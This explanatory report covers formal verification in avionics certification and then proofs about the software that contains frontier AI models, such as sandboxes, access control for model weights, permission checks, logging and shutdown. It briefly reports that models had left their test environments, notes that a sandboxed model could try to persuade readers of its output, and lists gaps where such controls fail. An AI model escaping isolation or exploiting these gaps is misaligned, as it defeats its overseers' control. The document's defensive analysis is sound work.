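Joyce worried that this might happen often. Some members of the drafting group could not see a practical way to detect unintended functions with the formal tools of the time. Without such a method, an applicant might have to do almost as much testing as if there had been no proof. Moy and Ledinot later described how Airbus met all four objectives by combining proof and review. Their account of Dassault covers all of them except the detection of extraneous code. The Airbus experience removes much of Joyce's worry for code whose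 functions have precise contracts, but it is weaker evidence for software whose purpose is hard to write down.

Structural coverage is not a perfect benchmark either. Wiels points out that people have found bugs in software that had passed certification, though it is hard to know whether the objectives were inadequate or the applicants had not met them thoroughly enough.

An applicant also can't make up for an incomplete proof of a component by adding a few tests. The drafting group concluded that it was only practical to establish coverage of a component by proof alone or by testing alone, but left open the possibility that researchers would find a way to combine them.

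A project can use proof for some components and tests for others. AdaCore recommends planning the boundary between them during design. In SPARK, the proof of one function depends only on the contracts of the functions it calls, not on how the developers verified those functions. Contracts are also executable, so if a module is too complicated to prove, its developers can test it instead, and the program can check during each test that the module satisfies its contract.

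### From source code to executable code

The limiter's proof is about its source code, but the aircraft runs the program that the compiler produces. GCC, a widely used compiler, has an option, -ffast-math, that speeds up calculations by letting the compiler assume, among other things, that NaN never occurs. If a developer turns it on, the compiler may delete the limiter's NaN check as unnecessary. The proof would still be correct for the source code but would no longer apply to the program on the aircraft.

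DO-333 therefore adds an objective called property preservation, which requires showing that what the engineers proved about the source code still holds for the compiled program. AdaCore calls this "an open topic", and applicants can approach it in several ways.

One way is to trace the compiled instructions back to the source code. At Level A, applicants already have to examine compiled code that does not trace to any source line. AdaCore notes that applicants who rely on proof must also verify that the traceable instructions behave correctly. This is easier if programmers avoid complicated language features and choose compiler options that preserve the structure of the source. Airbus examined the effects of its compiler options as part of this analysis. That kind of check should catch the problem with -ffast-math.

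Another way is to use a verified compiler such as CompCert, a C compiler that comes with a mathematical proof that the code it generates behaves as the source code specifies. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* describes an avionics process in which engineers proved properties of C code with two analysis tools, then used CompCert to carry the results over to the binary. CompCert's proof mainly covers the translation from C to assembly language, so the later steps that produce the binary still need other evidence.

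Moy, who manages SPARK at AdaCore, doubted that any reasonable approach could show that a compiler always preserves the meaning of programs. Given CompCert, this seems too pessimistic for C, but CompCert does not help a team that writes in SPARK. Moy recommends integration tests, which run the combined software. Developers first run them with the contracts switched on, so that the program checks each function's result as it goes. Moy argues that a compiler mistake would very probably make a contract fail. The developers then run the same tests with the contracts switched off and compare the outputs, in case the contracts changed how the compiler treated the rest of the code.

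This method adds fairly little work because the applicant needs integration tests anyway. AdaCore argues that it does not bring back the tests that the proof replaced, since its purpose is to check the compiler, not the requirements. But "very probably" is Moy's judgement, not a measured figure, and AdaCore sells the tools. The method could also fail on the limiter. The tests would reveal the missing NaN check only if one of them produced a NaN. Even then they could miss it, because a compiler that assumed NaN never occurred might have removed the same check from the contract.

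The applicant can avoid the compiler problem by analysing the executable code directly. This requires a mathematical model in which each machine instruction has the same effect as on the real processor. Such analysis is practical for a few properties, such as the longest time a program can take or the most memory its function calls can use at once. Moy and Ledinot considered it infeasible for many others, including whether a function calculates the right result.

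### Why some testing always remains

Brown and colleagues conclude that testing will always be mandatory and will remain the main way to verify executable code. The worked example in DO-333 likewise includes a note that functional tests are always necessary to establish that the overall system is correct. Proofs mostly replace tests of individual functions against detailed low-level requirements. Engineers test the requirements for the software as a whole on the target computer, because these are often written in English and meeting them may depend on timing and the behaviour of real hardware.

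The limiter could pass every check on its source code and compiled code and still move the elevator to the wrong angle. If the electronics that drive the elevator take commands in radians, they will treat a command of 25 degrees as 25 radians, or about 1,432 degrees, and push the surface as far as it can go. The proof would still be valid because the limiter's specification did not include units. An engineer would find the mistake by running the software on the real hardware, moving the stick and watching the elevator.

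## What happened when aircraft makers used proofs as certification evidence?

Airbus began using proofs in place of some tests in 2002, nine years before DO-333 was complete. Dassault-Aviation, which makes the Falcon business jets, started its own experiments in 2004. The American avionics company Rockwell Collins had been trying out formal methods since the early 1990s. Most of the public information about costs and results comes from these companies' own engineers.

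### Unit proof at Airbus

A unit test runs one small piece of a program, usually a single function, on chosen inputs and compares the outputs with the low-level requirements. Airbus replaced some of these tests with what it calls unit proof in parts of the critical software on the A380 and A350 airliners and the A400M military transport. As Souyris, Wiels and colleagues describe in *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products*, Airbus designers wrote low-level requirements for each unit, and programmers then turned each unit into a C function. This suited unit proof because each function had its own requirements to prove.

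During detailed design, an engineer writes these requirements as a contract in formal logic and specifies which data the function should read and set. A programmer then writes the function. The engineer gives the code and the contract to a theorem-proving tool called Caveat. The tool first works out which data the function actually reads and sets, so that the engineer can compare this with the design. It then tries to prove that the code satisfies the contract. If Caveat can't complete the proof, the engineer can rewrite the remaining formula step by step, under the tool's control, until it reduces to "true" or the engineer sees why it can't.

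Under DO-178B, Airbus used both proof and review to argue to the certification authorities that its contracts were complete. According to Moy and Ledinot, the same process meets all four of DO-333's substitutes for structural coverage. Engineers verify every assumption and manually review the contracts and unreachable code. Caveat checks that each contract specifies some behaviour for all possible inputs, and the comparison with the design is used to expose unintended data flow.

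Unit proof can miss errors in how functions interact, because engineers replace each called function with a stand-in and may be mistaken about what that function does. For example, one function might pass an angle in radians to another that expects degrees, even though each satisfies its own contract. Airbus was working on proofs about groups of functions to catch such errors. It did not try to prove whole programs against their requirements, because Souyris and colleagues knew of no cost-effective way to do so.

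Airbus still tested the integrated software against its high-level requirements, which it wrote informally. Unit proof also did not cover run-time errors, such as division by zero, which Airbus handled with coding rules, tests and reviews. Souyris and colleagues warn that such an error can invalidate a proof of another property, because the program may no longer behave as the proof assumes. They were preparing to use Astrée, an abstract interpretation tool, to rule these errors out. Astrée could analyse 500,000 lines of code with almost no false alarms, but only for the family of control programs its developers had specialised it for.

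Souyris and colleagues had another reason to keep testing. A new aircraft often has new flight-control computers as well as new software, and running thousands of software tests on those computers also reveals hardware faults. An Airbus team that replaced too many tests with proofs might therefore find those faults later.

According to Moy and Ledinot, unit proof took less effort overall than unit testing, even counting Airbus's extra analysis of the compiled code. They give no figure, but they say that much of the saving came in maintenance. Airbus had built the proof tool into its development system, so engineers could rerun the proofs automatically whenever the software changed. Unit tests can also run automatically, but if a programmer restructures a function, somebody may have to write new test cases to restore coverage. The contract used in a proof can stay the same as long as the function's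 intended behavior does.

### Robustness proofs at Dassault-Aviation

Dassault used proof to check the robustness of its flight-control software, meaning its ability to keep operating correctly despite abnormal inputs and conditions. A tool translated a graphical model into the software's C code, in units averaging about 50,000 lines. The model contained a few hundred assertions, statements that must always be true for the model to work properly. Most set a range for a number. For instance, an assertion might be that a square-root function never receives a negative input.

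Dassault had not previously tested these assertions. It tested the integrated software with a pilot and real hardware in the loop, and had concluded that designing extra tests to see what happened when an assertion failed would be costly and inconclusive. Instead, control engineers argued by hand that no external input could make an assertion fail.

The new process used Frama-C, a set of tools for analyzing C code, to do this reasoning. For instance, if a sensor reading is between 0 and 100 and the code subtracts 20, abstract interpretation gives a result between −20 and 80. Taking the square root would then raise an alarm because the result could be negative. Abstract interpretation proved about 85% of the assertions and also checked for run-time errors. Automated theorem provers handled the remaining assertions.

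A specialist needed about a month to set up the analysis and add a few assertions about the more complicated mathematical functions. The manual check had also taken about a person-month, but engineers had to repeat it for every release. Dassault therefore saved no time on the first release and about a person-month on each later one, though a large change to the algorithms could force the specialist to start again.

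For the checks that replaced test coverage, Dassault widened the input ranges to include abnormal values, and its only other assumptions were those needed to represent the computer's arithmetic. Colleagues reviewed the assertions for completeness, which was fairly easy because about 90% of them were simple ranges. Designers specified the data flow in the graphical model, and Dassault relied on a qualified code generator to preserve it in the C code.

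Because the proofs replaced human analysis, these results provide little evidence about the cost of proof compared with testing. The saving was also small next to the cost of certification. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey about a software verification tool, puts Level A certification for a complex avionics system at $25 million or more, and the code at about $100 a line. At that rate, one of Dassault's 50,000-line units would cost $5 million, although code that a tool generates from a model is presumably cheaper.

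### Which techniques suit which objectives

In 2012, NASA commissioned Boeing and Rockwell Collins to show how applicants could use DO-333, because it expected them to need more guidance than the supplement gave. Cofer and Miller of Rockwell Collins led the resulting case studies. They applied theorem proving, model checking and abstract interpretation, one in each study, to a two-channel flight guidance system, which compares the aircraft's actual path with the intended one and calculates how to correct it. They concentrated on the evidence that each method could produce for DO-178C's verification objectives. The studies show applicants how to assemble that evidence, but NASA did not intend them to represent a complete certification effort, so they do not show whether a regulator would accept it.

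Researchers at East China Normal University later worked through the Level A verification process for an air data computer, which converts pressure and temperature measurements into values such as airspeed. Their paper, *Formal Analysis and Verification of Airborne Software Based on DO-333* (2020), assigns a method to each stage.

| Item | Method | Objective |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements and design | Formal models in a language called Event-B, with proofs in its tool, Rodin | Compliance and traceability |
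| Source code | Contracts, with proofs in a tool for C called VCC | Compliance with the requirements |
| Source code | Static analysis with a tool called PolySpace | Absence of run-time errors |
| Executable code | Tracing compiled instructions back to a small set of source-code structures | Property preservation |

The researchers found 16 errors by combining formal verification with review, so it is unclear how many the proofs alone would have found. They also note that some objectives may still require tests on the target computer.

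Rockwell Collins had more experience with real products. Miller reports in *Lessons From Twenty Years of Industrial Formal Methods* that model checking worked best on logic made up of true-or-false values and short lists of options, such as the part of a business-jet flight control system that decides which flight modes are active. The company found 26 errors in an early version of that logic, 17 of them with a model checker. Its engineers thought testing and inspection could have missed 13 of those 17. On a cockpit display system, the company checked 563 properties and found 98 errors in early versions of the design. By the end, the developers were running the checks themselves after every change.

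The US Air Force paid for a comparison of model checking and testing on the flight software of an uncrewed aircraft from Lockheed Martin. Two teams, one using each method, worked separately from the same requirements. The model-checking team found 12 errors. The testing team spent almost 50% more time and found none. Miller admits that the testing was not comprehensive, which made the comparison somewhat unfair. Lockheed Martin graded six of the errors for severity, and none was serious enough to affect flight safety. Three of the others concerned requirements that the programmers had not yet implemented. But many of the 12 errors involved combinations of nearly simultaneous failures, which testers would have struggled to find.

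The method did less well on the part of a similar aircraft's software that calculates commands for six control surfaces. This code relied heavily on floating-point numbers, which the model checker could not handle directly, so the engineers converted them to a simpler format and lost some precision. They found five errors, but the conversion made the analysis unsound, so it could not guarantee that the software was correct. Miller considered this a serious limitation because most industrial systems use floating-point numbers.

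### What a proof cost, and how one certifier checked it

Theorem proving can handle harder problems, but the first attempt may take a great deal of work. In 1993 and 1994, Rockwell Collins and the research institute SRI International proved that the microcode (the processor's internal program) for 11 instructions of an avionics processor was correct. This took about 308 hours per instruction, including training and management. On their next processor, they proved 57 instructions at about 38 hours each. The work went faster partly because the designers had made the second processor simpler and easier to verify. But the team could also reuse its earlier work, and the designers now knew enough to write the formal specifications themselves. Miller concluded that the work a company's first project takes is a poor predictor of how much later ones will take.

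A later processor in the same family, the AAMP7G, had to keep programs separate so that secret data could not leak from one to another. Rockwell Collins proved this separation and submitted the proof for security certification, a separate process from DO-178C. Evaluators from the US National Security Agency first checked whether the theorem was the right one. They then compared every trusted line of microcode with the corresponding line of the formal model to check that the model neither omitted nor added anything. This comparison took up most of the review. Finally, the certifiers reran the proof at their own site with a trusted copy of the theorem prover.

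In 2005 the processor received a certificate to handle unclassified and top-secret data at the same time. The certifiers did not have to take the company's word that the proof was valid, because a computer could recheck it fairly easily. Most of the human effort went into making sure the proof was about the right device.

### How widely have applicants used proof since 2011?

Hayhurst observed in *Mending the Gap* that few developers had used formal methods for certification credit under DO-178B. DO-333 removed one obstacle, but it is hard to tell how many applicants have used it since. *Software is infrastructure* (2025) lists Airbus, Dassault, Collins Aerospace (the successor to Rockwell Collins) and Rolls-Royce as aerospace users of formal verification. The first three had started using it before DO-333 existed. AdaCore explains how a project using SPARK would claim credit for reduced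 testing, but presents this as a use case, not the history of a named aircraft.

This is weak evidence that nobody else uses proof. Miller points out that companies have less reason than researchers to publicise their use of formal methods. But if many applicants had dropped large numbers of tests because of DO-333, tool vendors would probably be advertising it.

Some companies also benefit from formal tools without asking a regulator to accept a proof. Rolls-Royce used a model checker to generate test cases for safety-critical software, so its evidence still consisted of tests. *Software is infrastructure* estimates that writing fewer test cases by hand can save hundreds of person-days on a large avionics system. That saving is far larger than the one Dassault reported for its proofs, and a cautious certification manager would probably accept generated tests more readily than proofs.

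Most of the reasons given for slow uptake concern people and procedures. *You keep using that word* (2015) found that most avionics developers did not know formal methods and that most makers of formal tools were unfamiliar with the certification process. The air data computer researchers blamed DO-333 for not explaining how to choose a method or tool for each objective. NASA's *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools under DO-330* noted that formal tools had rarely been qualified, which is generally required before an applicant can use their output as evidence. Tools are also still hard for non-specialist engineers to use, and *Applying Formal Methods Tools to an Electronic Warfare Codebase (Experience report)* (2026), written from their point of view, calls for tools that are easier to use and more automated.

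Miller's explanation is that once a company has trained hundreds of engineers in one set of tools and the authorities have accepted the results, it will change its process only for a very good reason. Rockwell Collins therefore built software that translated its engineers' existing design models into the languages of the formal tools. Applicants may also fear more scrutiny from the certifier. Verification Academy's *Understanding Formal Methods for Use in DO-254 Programs* describes this fear among project teams that want to use formal methods in the related field of airborne electronic hardware.

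Money probably matters as well. Dassault only broke even on its first release, and Rockwell Collins's first processor proofs were very expensive, so a manager with one aircraft to certify may see little benefit. The savings go mainly to companies that expect to update the same software for years.

### Errors in the requirements

Moy and Ledinot, who favour formal verification, warn that the errors found in systems already in service tend to be in the requirements, not the code. Writing requirements in formal notation can help find some of these errors. Rockwell Collins found two errors in its first processor before proving anything, because trying to write an exact specification exposed ambiguities in the informal one.

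But a requirement can be exact and still be dangerous. The 737 MAX's flight-control software behaved as specified in both crashes, so if Boeing had used unit proof on it, the proofs would probably have succeeded.

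## What can be proved about the software around a frontier AI model?

Airbus could prove its flight software correct, function by function, because engineers had written down what each function should do. Nobody can write such a description for most of what a frontier AI model does. But the model runs inside ordinary software, which feeds it data, carries out its actions and can stop it. A safety case may depend on at least five controls in that software, and engineers can state an exact property that each must satisfy.

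| Control | A property that engineers can state exactly |
|---|---|
| Isolation of a test environment | No program inside it can change anything outside it, whatever code it runs |
| Access control for model weights | No program without permission can read any part of the weights |
| Permission checks on an agent's actions | No action runs unless the current rules allow it or an authorised person has approved it |
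| Logging | Every action has a record on disk before it takes effect, and no program can alter the record later |
| Shutdown | After a stop command, no further action takes effect, and every process ends within five seconds |

The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. An agent is a model that acts through tools, for instance by running commands or sending emails. In 2026, AI laboratories reported that models had left their test environments, so a safety case can't assume that a model will stay isolated. Most published proofs are about comparable software, such as operating systems, rather than the laboratories' own.

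### The seL4 kernel

Isolation and access control depend on the operating system's kernel, because a program may be able to escape a closed environment by exploiting a kernel bug.

The best-known proof about a kernel is still the one for seL4, whose C code researchers in Australia first verified in 2009. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) puts the effort at 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C, or about 23 lines of proof per line of code. At that rate, verifying Linux, which has more than 30 million lines, would take roughly 69,000 person-years. Most of those lines are drivers that any one computer doesn't need, but even a small part of Linux would have been highly impractical to verify.

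In seL4, a program can use a piece of memory or a communication channel only if it holds a capability, an unforgeable token that lists what the program may do. Researchers later proved that the kernel stops programs from changing data (integrity) or reading it (confidentiality) without a capability that allows it. These properties are close to those in the table for isolation and for model weights. If a laboratory kept an agent's tools and the weights in separate parts of an seL4 system, with no capability connecting them, the proof would rule out a kernel bug that gave one access to the other.

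The confidentiality proof would not rule out a mistake in handing out capabilities. If an engineer gave the tools access to the weights to debug something and forgot to remove it, the kernel would correctly let the tools read them. The proof also does not cover timing channels, in which one program works out another's data from how long operations take.

### A whole operating system in 102 days

The human effort required has since fallen sharply. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) reports a proof about the kernel of xv6, a small teaching operating system. The kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly code, about the size of seL4, and was not designed with verification in mind. AI agents helped write 1.6 million lines of proof. The researchers planned the work in detail, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as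 long as their paper. They did not have to read the proofs, because Rocq, a proof checker, checked them. A proof checker is a small program that checks each step of a finished proof, however the proof was found.

The work took 102 days, including the time to build the tools, and uncovered 11 bugs in xv6. The comparison with seL4 is only rough, since the two teams proved different things and the xv6 team could learn from the earlier seL4 work. In some ways the xv6 result goes further, because it covers several processor cores running at once and a disk controller that writes directly to memory.

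Its main theorem is relevant to four of the five controls. For isolation, it establishes that no user program can corrupt the kernel's memory. A user can also run an unverified program in a sandbox, a closed-off environment for untrusted software, where it can't modify any files except those it receives already open. The program can still print anything to the screen, so a model in the sandbox could try to persuade whoever reads its output.

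A proof can show that a file system stays consistent if the power fails at any moment, even while several programs are writing to it. In one of Kaashoek and Zeldovich's examples, a user saves a word to a file and restarts the computer, and the word must still be there. Such a proof would help show that log records survive a crash, but not that the logging software writes a record for every action.

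The theorem says less about weights, because it doesn't show that one program can't learn another's data. seL4 is the better precedent for that.

Shutdown is harder because it combines two kinds of requirement. "No further action takes effect" is a safety property in the technical sense, meaning that something bad never happens. "Every process ends" is a liveness property, meaning that something good eventually happens. The xv6 proof covers no liveness properties, so a kernel that never printed anything would satisfy the theorem, and the researchers suggest running the system to check that it responds. The theorem does guarantee that switching the power off and on returns the system to a specified state, whatever program the sandbox has run. For a single machine, this covers a good part of what an operator wants from a stop button.

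Engineers can at least state both kinds of requirement precisely. As Wayne (2026), in *What TLA+ can and can't check*, explains, TLA+, a language for describing the design of systems with many parts, writes "always P" as `[]P` and "eventually P" as `<>P`. The liveness half of the shutdown property would then be:

```
[](stop_command => <>all_processes_ended)
```

This formula sets no deadline, so processes that ended after a year would satisfy it. Proving the five-second limit requires a clock in the formal model and a bound on how long the real software takes. Avionics tools can calculate such a bound for one program on one processor, but a frontier AI model may be running on thousands of machines that have to receive the command over a network.

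### How Anthropic and Theorem turned tests into proofs

A program can have a dangerous bug even if the kernel beneath it works perfectly. Software around a model typically relies on many libraries, which are packages of ready-made code that decompress files, read documents or decode images. If a library writes past the end of the memory set aside for its output, an attacker may be able to use a carefully built file to take over the program that opens it.

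Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) presented a large set of proofs that, under stated conditions, such failures cannot happen. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team worked on the proofs with Theorem, a formal methods company. They started with OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that tests open-source software by fuzzing, or running a program on huge numbers of random or slightly altered inputs to see whether it crashes.

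Each fuzz test has an entry point, a short piece of code that takes a string of bytes and passes it to the library. The test already contains most of a specification, because a programmer has decided which functions to call and that they should not crash. What it lacks is the word "every". The team converted the tests automatically into statements that amount to this:

> For every input smaller than 64 MB, the program exits normally.

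According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), a normal exit means no crash, no memory-safety error and no failed assertion (a check programmers write into the code for a condition that must be true). Claude, Anthropic's model, proved normal exit for 239 fuzz-test entry points in 123 libraries. Nobody had to write each specification from scratch, and writing specifications is a large part of what made verifying seL4 slow.

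Random tests can easily miss a bug that only one unusual input triggers, as with the absolute-value function. Modern fuzzers do much better than random tests because they favour inputs that reach new parts of the code, but they cannot try every input. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that Claude, while attempting the proofs, found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One was a memory overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML documents.

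The team proved properties of compiled code for RISC-V, an open processor design with a fairly simple set of instructions. Working on the compiled program meant they did not have to trust the compiler, so they did not need a separate argument of the kind that DO-333 requires under property preservation. It also let them verify existing libraries without rewriting them in a language designed for proof.

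The proofs are long. A program of about 18,000 instructions needed around 600,000 lines of proof, or 33 lines per instruction, and the whole set is about 180 million lines, 900 times as many as the original seL4 proof. No person could review that much, so confidence in it depends on Rocq. The acknowledgments in *Pre-QED* (2026) confirm that the proofs are public, so outsiders don't have to take the result on trust.

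The guarantee for these 123 libraries covers only the functions that the fuzz tests call, on one processor family and inside a mathematical model of Linux. OpenNET lists several exclusions, including programs that run multiple threads (tasks that share the same memory), faulty hardware, and dynamic linking, in which a program loads its libraries when it starts. Most real installations differ from the model in at least one of these respects.

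Freedom from crashes is also a weak specification. Like the elevator limiter that always returned 0, a decompression library that always produced an empty file would pass. The team used stronger specifications in two cases. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, follows the published standard for its file format. It also wrote an interpreter for part of Python and proved that the interpreter matches a formal description of how Python behaves.

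That description could itself have been wrong, so the team ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs through both the new interpreter and the standard one. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the roughly 850 differences were all edge cases the team already knew about. Agents often write and run Python code, so a verified interpreter could be useful in a test environment. Comparing a new interpreter with the standard one is a sensible way to check a specification that nobody can derive from a short written requirement.

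Other teams have kept people more closely involved. Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues (2026) used agents to build proofs about parts of another compression library in *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST*, but only humans could approve changes to the models and specifications. The proofs concern the source code and assume stated conditions on each function's inputs.

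### A complete program on an ordinary processor

Most servers and personal computers use x86 or ARM processors, not RISC-V. The RISC-V proofs also used musl, a simpler alternative to glibc, the standard library that ordinary Linux programs use. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes an attempt to close this gap. Zellic, a security company, and its partner V12 started in mid-September 2026 and published a proof about a complete x86 program six weeks later. The proof covers the program from when Linux starts it until it exits, including its use of memory, input and output.

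A simple C program is much harder to verify with glibc on x86 than with musl on RISC-V, because it executes about ten times as many distinct instructions before it reaches the programmer's own code. For example, musl's function for comparing two pieces of text has 14 instructions, while the version glibc uses on Zellic's processor has 316 because it is heavily optimised for speed.

The theorem covers every run, and any run that reaches the programmer's code must end in a specified way. The program may still crash or get stuck while glibc is starting up, but the theorem limits what else it may do then. The theorem also assumes a processor identical to the one in Zellic's development machine, a kernel that never refuses a request for memory, and no interference from outside the process. The program has a single thread and includes its own copy of glibc. Leip presents the work as a research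 preview, and it covers far fewer programs than the RISC-V study. Its main value is removing one reason to think such proofs would stay confined to simple processors.

### Sixteen fixes to an agent toolkit

The software layer that connects a model to its tools usually handles permission checks. Anthropic's version is the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents. In September 2026, Boris Cherny, who leads the company's coding product Claude Code, said he had asked a Claude model to formalise the toolkit in TLA+ and Lean, another language for machine-checked proofs. A couple of short prompts led to 16 proposed code changes that fixed bugs and race conditions.

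A race condition is an error that appears only when events happen in an unlucky order. Suppose an agent asks to delete a temporary file and the permission check approves it. If another process makes the file name point to an important file before the deletion runs, the agent deletes the important file even though the check worked. Testers rarely reproduce the exact timing, but a tool that explores every possible order of events will find the error if its model of the system includes both processes.

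Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, accept that the bugs were real but point out that this kind of exercise does not show the toolkit is now correct. When a language model reads the code and writes its own formal version, any proof is about that version, which may omit an error path that exists in the real program. They cite a test in which Claude had to describe the code of etcd, a database that keeps copies of its data consistent across several machines. The result passed every automatic check, but it was essentially the textbook description of the algorithm and had little to do with etcd's code. Across leading models, such descriptions scored near 100% for correct syntax and about 46% for matching the code.

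The statement to be proved can also be wrong. In another of their examples, a tool had to formalise a mistaken calculation that began with 3ˣ = 5, and it declared *x* to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies the equation, so the assumption was impossible, like the mistyped range in the elevator example, and the mistaken calculation could be proved. The equivalent in a permission system would be a proof that no unapproved action ever runs, in a model where agents never request one.

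Developers can avoid some of this by generating the program from the verified definitions. In *Trustworthy Software Project Generation*, Fang and Xiong (2026) had an agent build a program that imitates a RISC-V processor. The agent wrote the core in Rocq, proved properties of it, and used a tool to translate it into 2,848 lines of C++, within 30 minutes and without human help. The proof did not cover the input and output code, so the researchers tested that part instead. They also had to assume that the translation tool was correct.

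A permission check decides whether the rules allow an action. That decision is a calculation on known data, so a developer could prove that it follows the rules. It is harder to prove that every action passes through the check.

Linux already has a similar gatekeeping problem. Users can load small BPF programs into the kernel, for example to filter network traffic, and the kernel must reject unsafe ones. In one approach, each program comes with a safety certificate that the kernel checks. *Keel* (2026) describes a checker for this purpose that has been proved sound. Its developers also fuzzed it with about 64 million altered certificates to test whether the compiled C code behaved as the proof assumed. Keel never crashed or hung. An unverified checker given the same certificates had several bugs, two of which only fuzzing revealed.

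### What stays unproved in a real deployment

Proofs about separate pieces of software do not amount to a proof about a data centre. Every result above relies on a model of the hardware, and the model can be wrong. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found a bug in the official formal description of RISC-V that they were using. If they had missed it, they might have proved their theorem about a processor that behaves differently from any real one. Real chips can also have design faults or fail.

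Drivers are a larger gap for AI. The xv6 proof includes its own driver code for a disk and simple text connections, but frontier models run on large numbers of graphics processors or similar chips, whose drivers are long, complicated and often closed to outsiders. These chips can write directly to a computer's memory, so a driver bug could break the isolation that even a verified program depends on.

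Verified code may run on top of unverified code. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the blogger kirancodes fuzzed a verified implementation of zlib and found a memory overflow in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program needs. The proof about zlib was still valid, but it did not cover the runtime.

Concurrent software also remains difficult to verify. The RISC-V library proofs and Zellic's proof both leave out threads. The xv6 proof covers several cores, but it assumes that one core's changes to memory become visible to the others in a particular order, and the RISC-V standard permits processors that do not guarantee that order. None of these proofs covers computers that exchange messages over a network, where messages can arrive late or not at all.

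Configuration can defeat all of the table's controls even if the code has no bugs. An administrator might open a network port for an experiment, copy the weights to a backup server with weaker protection, or turn off logging because the disk is full. A laboratory could write some rules for configuration formally and check each configuration against them automatically, but it would first need a complete list of its machines and connections.

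People with legitimate access are even harder to cover with a proof. In 2024, a trusted maintainer of XZ Utils, the project that includes liblzma, hid a back door in its official release. A proof that the library never crashes might not have exposed it, because a back door can work without causing a crash. Even if an agent's permission checks are flawless, the person on duty may approve every request without reading it.

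## What can be proved about the neural network itself?

A trained neural network is a long calculation with known numbers, so engineers can write an exact formal model of it quite easily. Stating what the network should do is much harder. For example, nobody can write a specification that requires an image classifier to answer "cat" for every picture of a cat, because nobody has a formal definition of such a picture. Most proofs about neural networks therefore establish a weaker property called local robustness.

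### Local robustness

Local robustness starts from an input *x* whose correct output somebody already knows, such as a photo that a person has labelled "cat". It means that for every input within a small distance ε of *x*, the output stays acceptable. Researchers usually measure distance as the largest change to any single input value:

> For every x′ such that |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for all i, the output f(x′) is acceptable.

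For a classifier, "acceptable" usually means that the correct label still gets the highest score. A common choice of ε for images is 1/255, which lets each colour value of each pixel move up or down by one step. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 such values, so even this small neighbourhood contains 3^3,072 images, a number with 1,466 digits.

A proof of local robustness covers only one photo and slight variations of it. It does not guarantee anything about other photos, or that the person who labelled the photo chose the right label.

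### An interval bound worked by hand

Most of the networks in this field use a function called ReLU, which leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with 0. A very small network might be:

```
h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
h2 = ReLU(x1 - x2)
y  = h1 - h2
```

Suppose *x* is (1, 1) and ε is 0.1, so both inputs lie between 0.9 and 1.1. The output is acceptable if *y* > 1.7. The simplest way to attempt a proof is to track these ranges through the network, as abstract interpretation does with sensor readings.

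| Quantity | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| x1 + x2 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| h1 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| x1 − x2 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| h2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| y | 1.8 − 0.2 = 1.6 | 2.2 − 0 = 2.2 |

This proves that *y* ≥ 1.6, but the true minimum is 1.8. If x1 ≤ x2, then h2 is 0 and *y* = x1 + x2, which is at least 1.8. If x1 > x2, then *y* = (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2) = 2 × x2, which is also at least 1.8. So *y* > 1.7 is true, but this method can't prove it.

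The method fails because it combines the lowest h1 with the highest h2, which cannot occur together. The lowest h1 occurs when both inputs are 0.9, but the highest h2 occurs when x1 is 1.1. In a network with many layers, these errors compound, and the final range may be too wide to prove anything useful.

### Branching and tighter bounds

One remedy is to cut the input region into pieces and bound the output on each piece separately. If we cut the range of x1 in half, the method gives *y* ≥ 1.7 in both halves, which is just too weak to prove the property. With four pieces, it gives *y* ≥ 1.75 in each, which is enough. This works well for two inputs, but halving the range of every value in a 32-by-32 colour image would produce 2^3,072 pieces.

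Another remedy is to use tighter bounds that keep track of how each neuron depends on the inputs. When its input lies between −0.2 and 0.2, ReLU never rises above the straight line that joins its values at the two ends, so h2 ≤ 0.5 × (x1 − x2) + 0.1. Since x1 + x2 is always positive here, h1 is exactly x1 + x2. Putting these together:

```
y ≥ (x1 + x2) - 0.5(x1 - x2) - 0.1
  = 0.5·x1 + 1.5·x2 - 0.1
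  ≥ 1.7
```

This takes a single pass with no cutting, but it also falls just short. The remaining error comes from the bend in ReLU at zero, so the tool can split the problem there instead. In one case x1 − x2 is negative and h2 is 0, and in the other x1 − x2 is positive and h2 equals it. Neither case contains the bend, so the tool gets the exact minimum of 1.8 in both.

The best current tools combine the two ideas in a method called branch and bound. They compute straight-line bounds, split a neuron if the bounds are too loose, and drop each case as soon as they have proved it. With exact arithmetic and unlimited time, this method would prove or disprove any such property of a ReLU network. But every split can double the number of cases, and *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) identified this exponential growth as the limit on the approach. A network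 with 300 neurons could in principle need 2^300 cases, or about 2 × 10^90. In practice, most neurons stay on one side of zero when ε is small, and tools can drop most cases early. A larger ε leaves more neurons undecided, so it can be far harder to prove something about a wide neighbourhood than a narrow one.

### From collision avoidance to image classifiers

The best-known early success was with ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. Its prototype used 45 networks, each with 300 neurons and about 13,000 parameters (learned numbers). Each network takes only five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft, and scores five possible pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn. Engineers could state properties of these networks that mattered for safety, for example that a network must not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight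 ahead and approaching.

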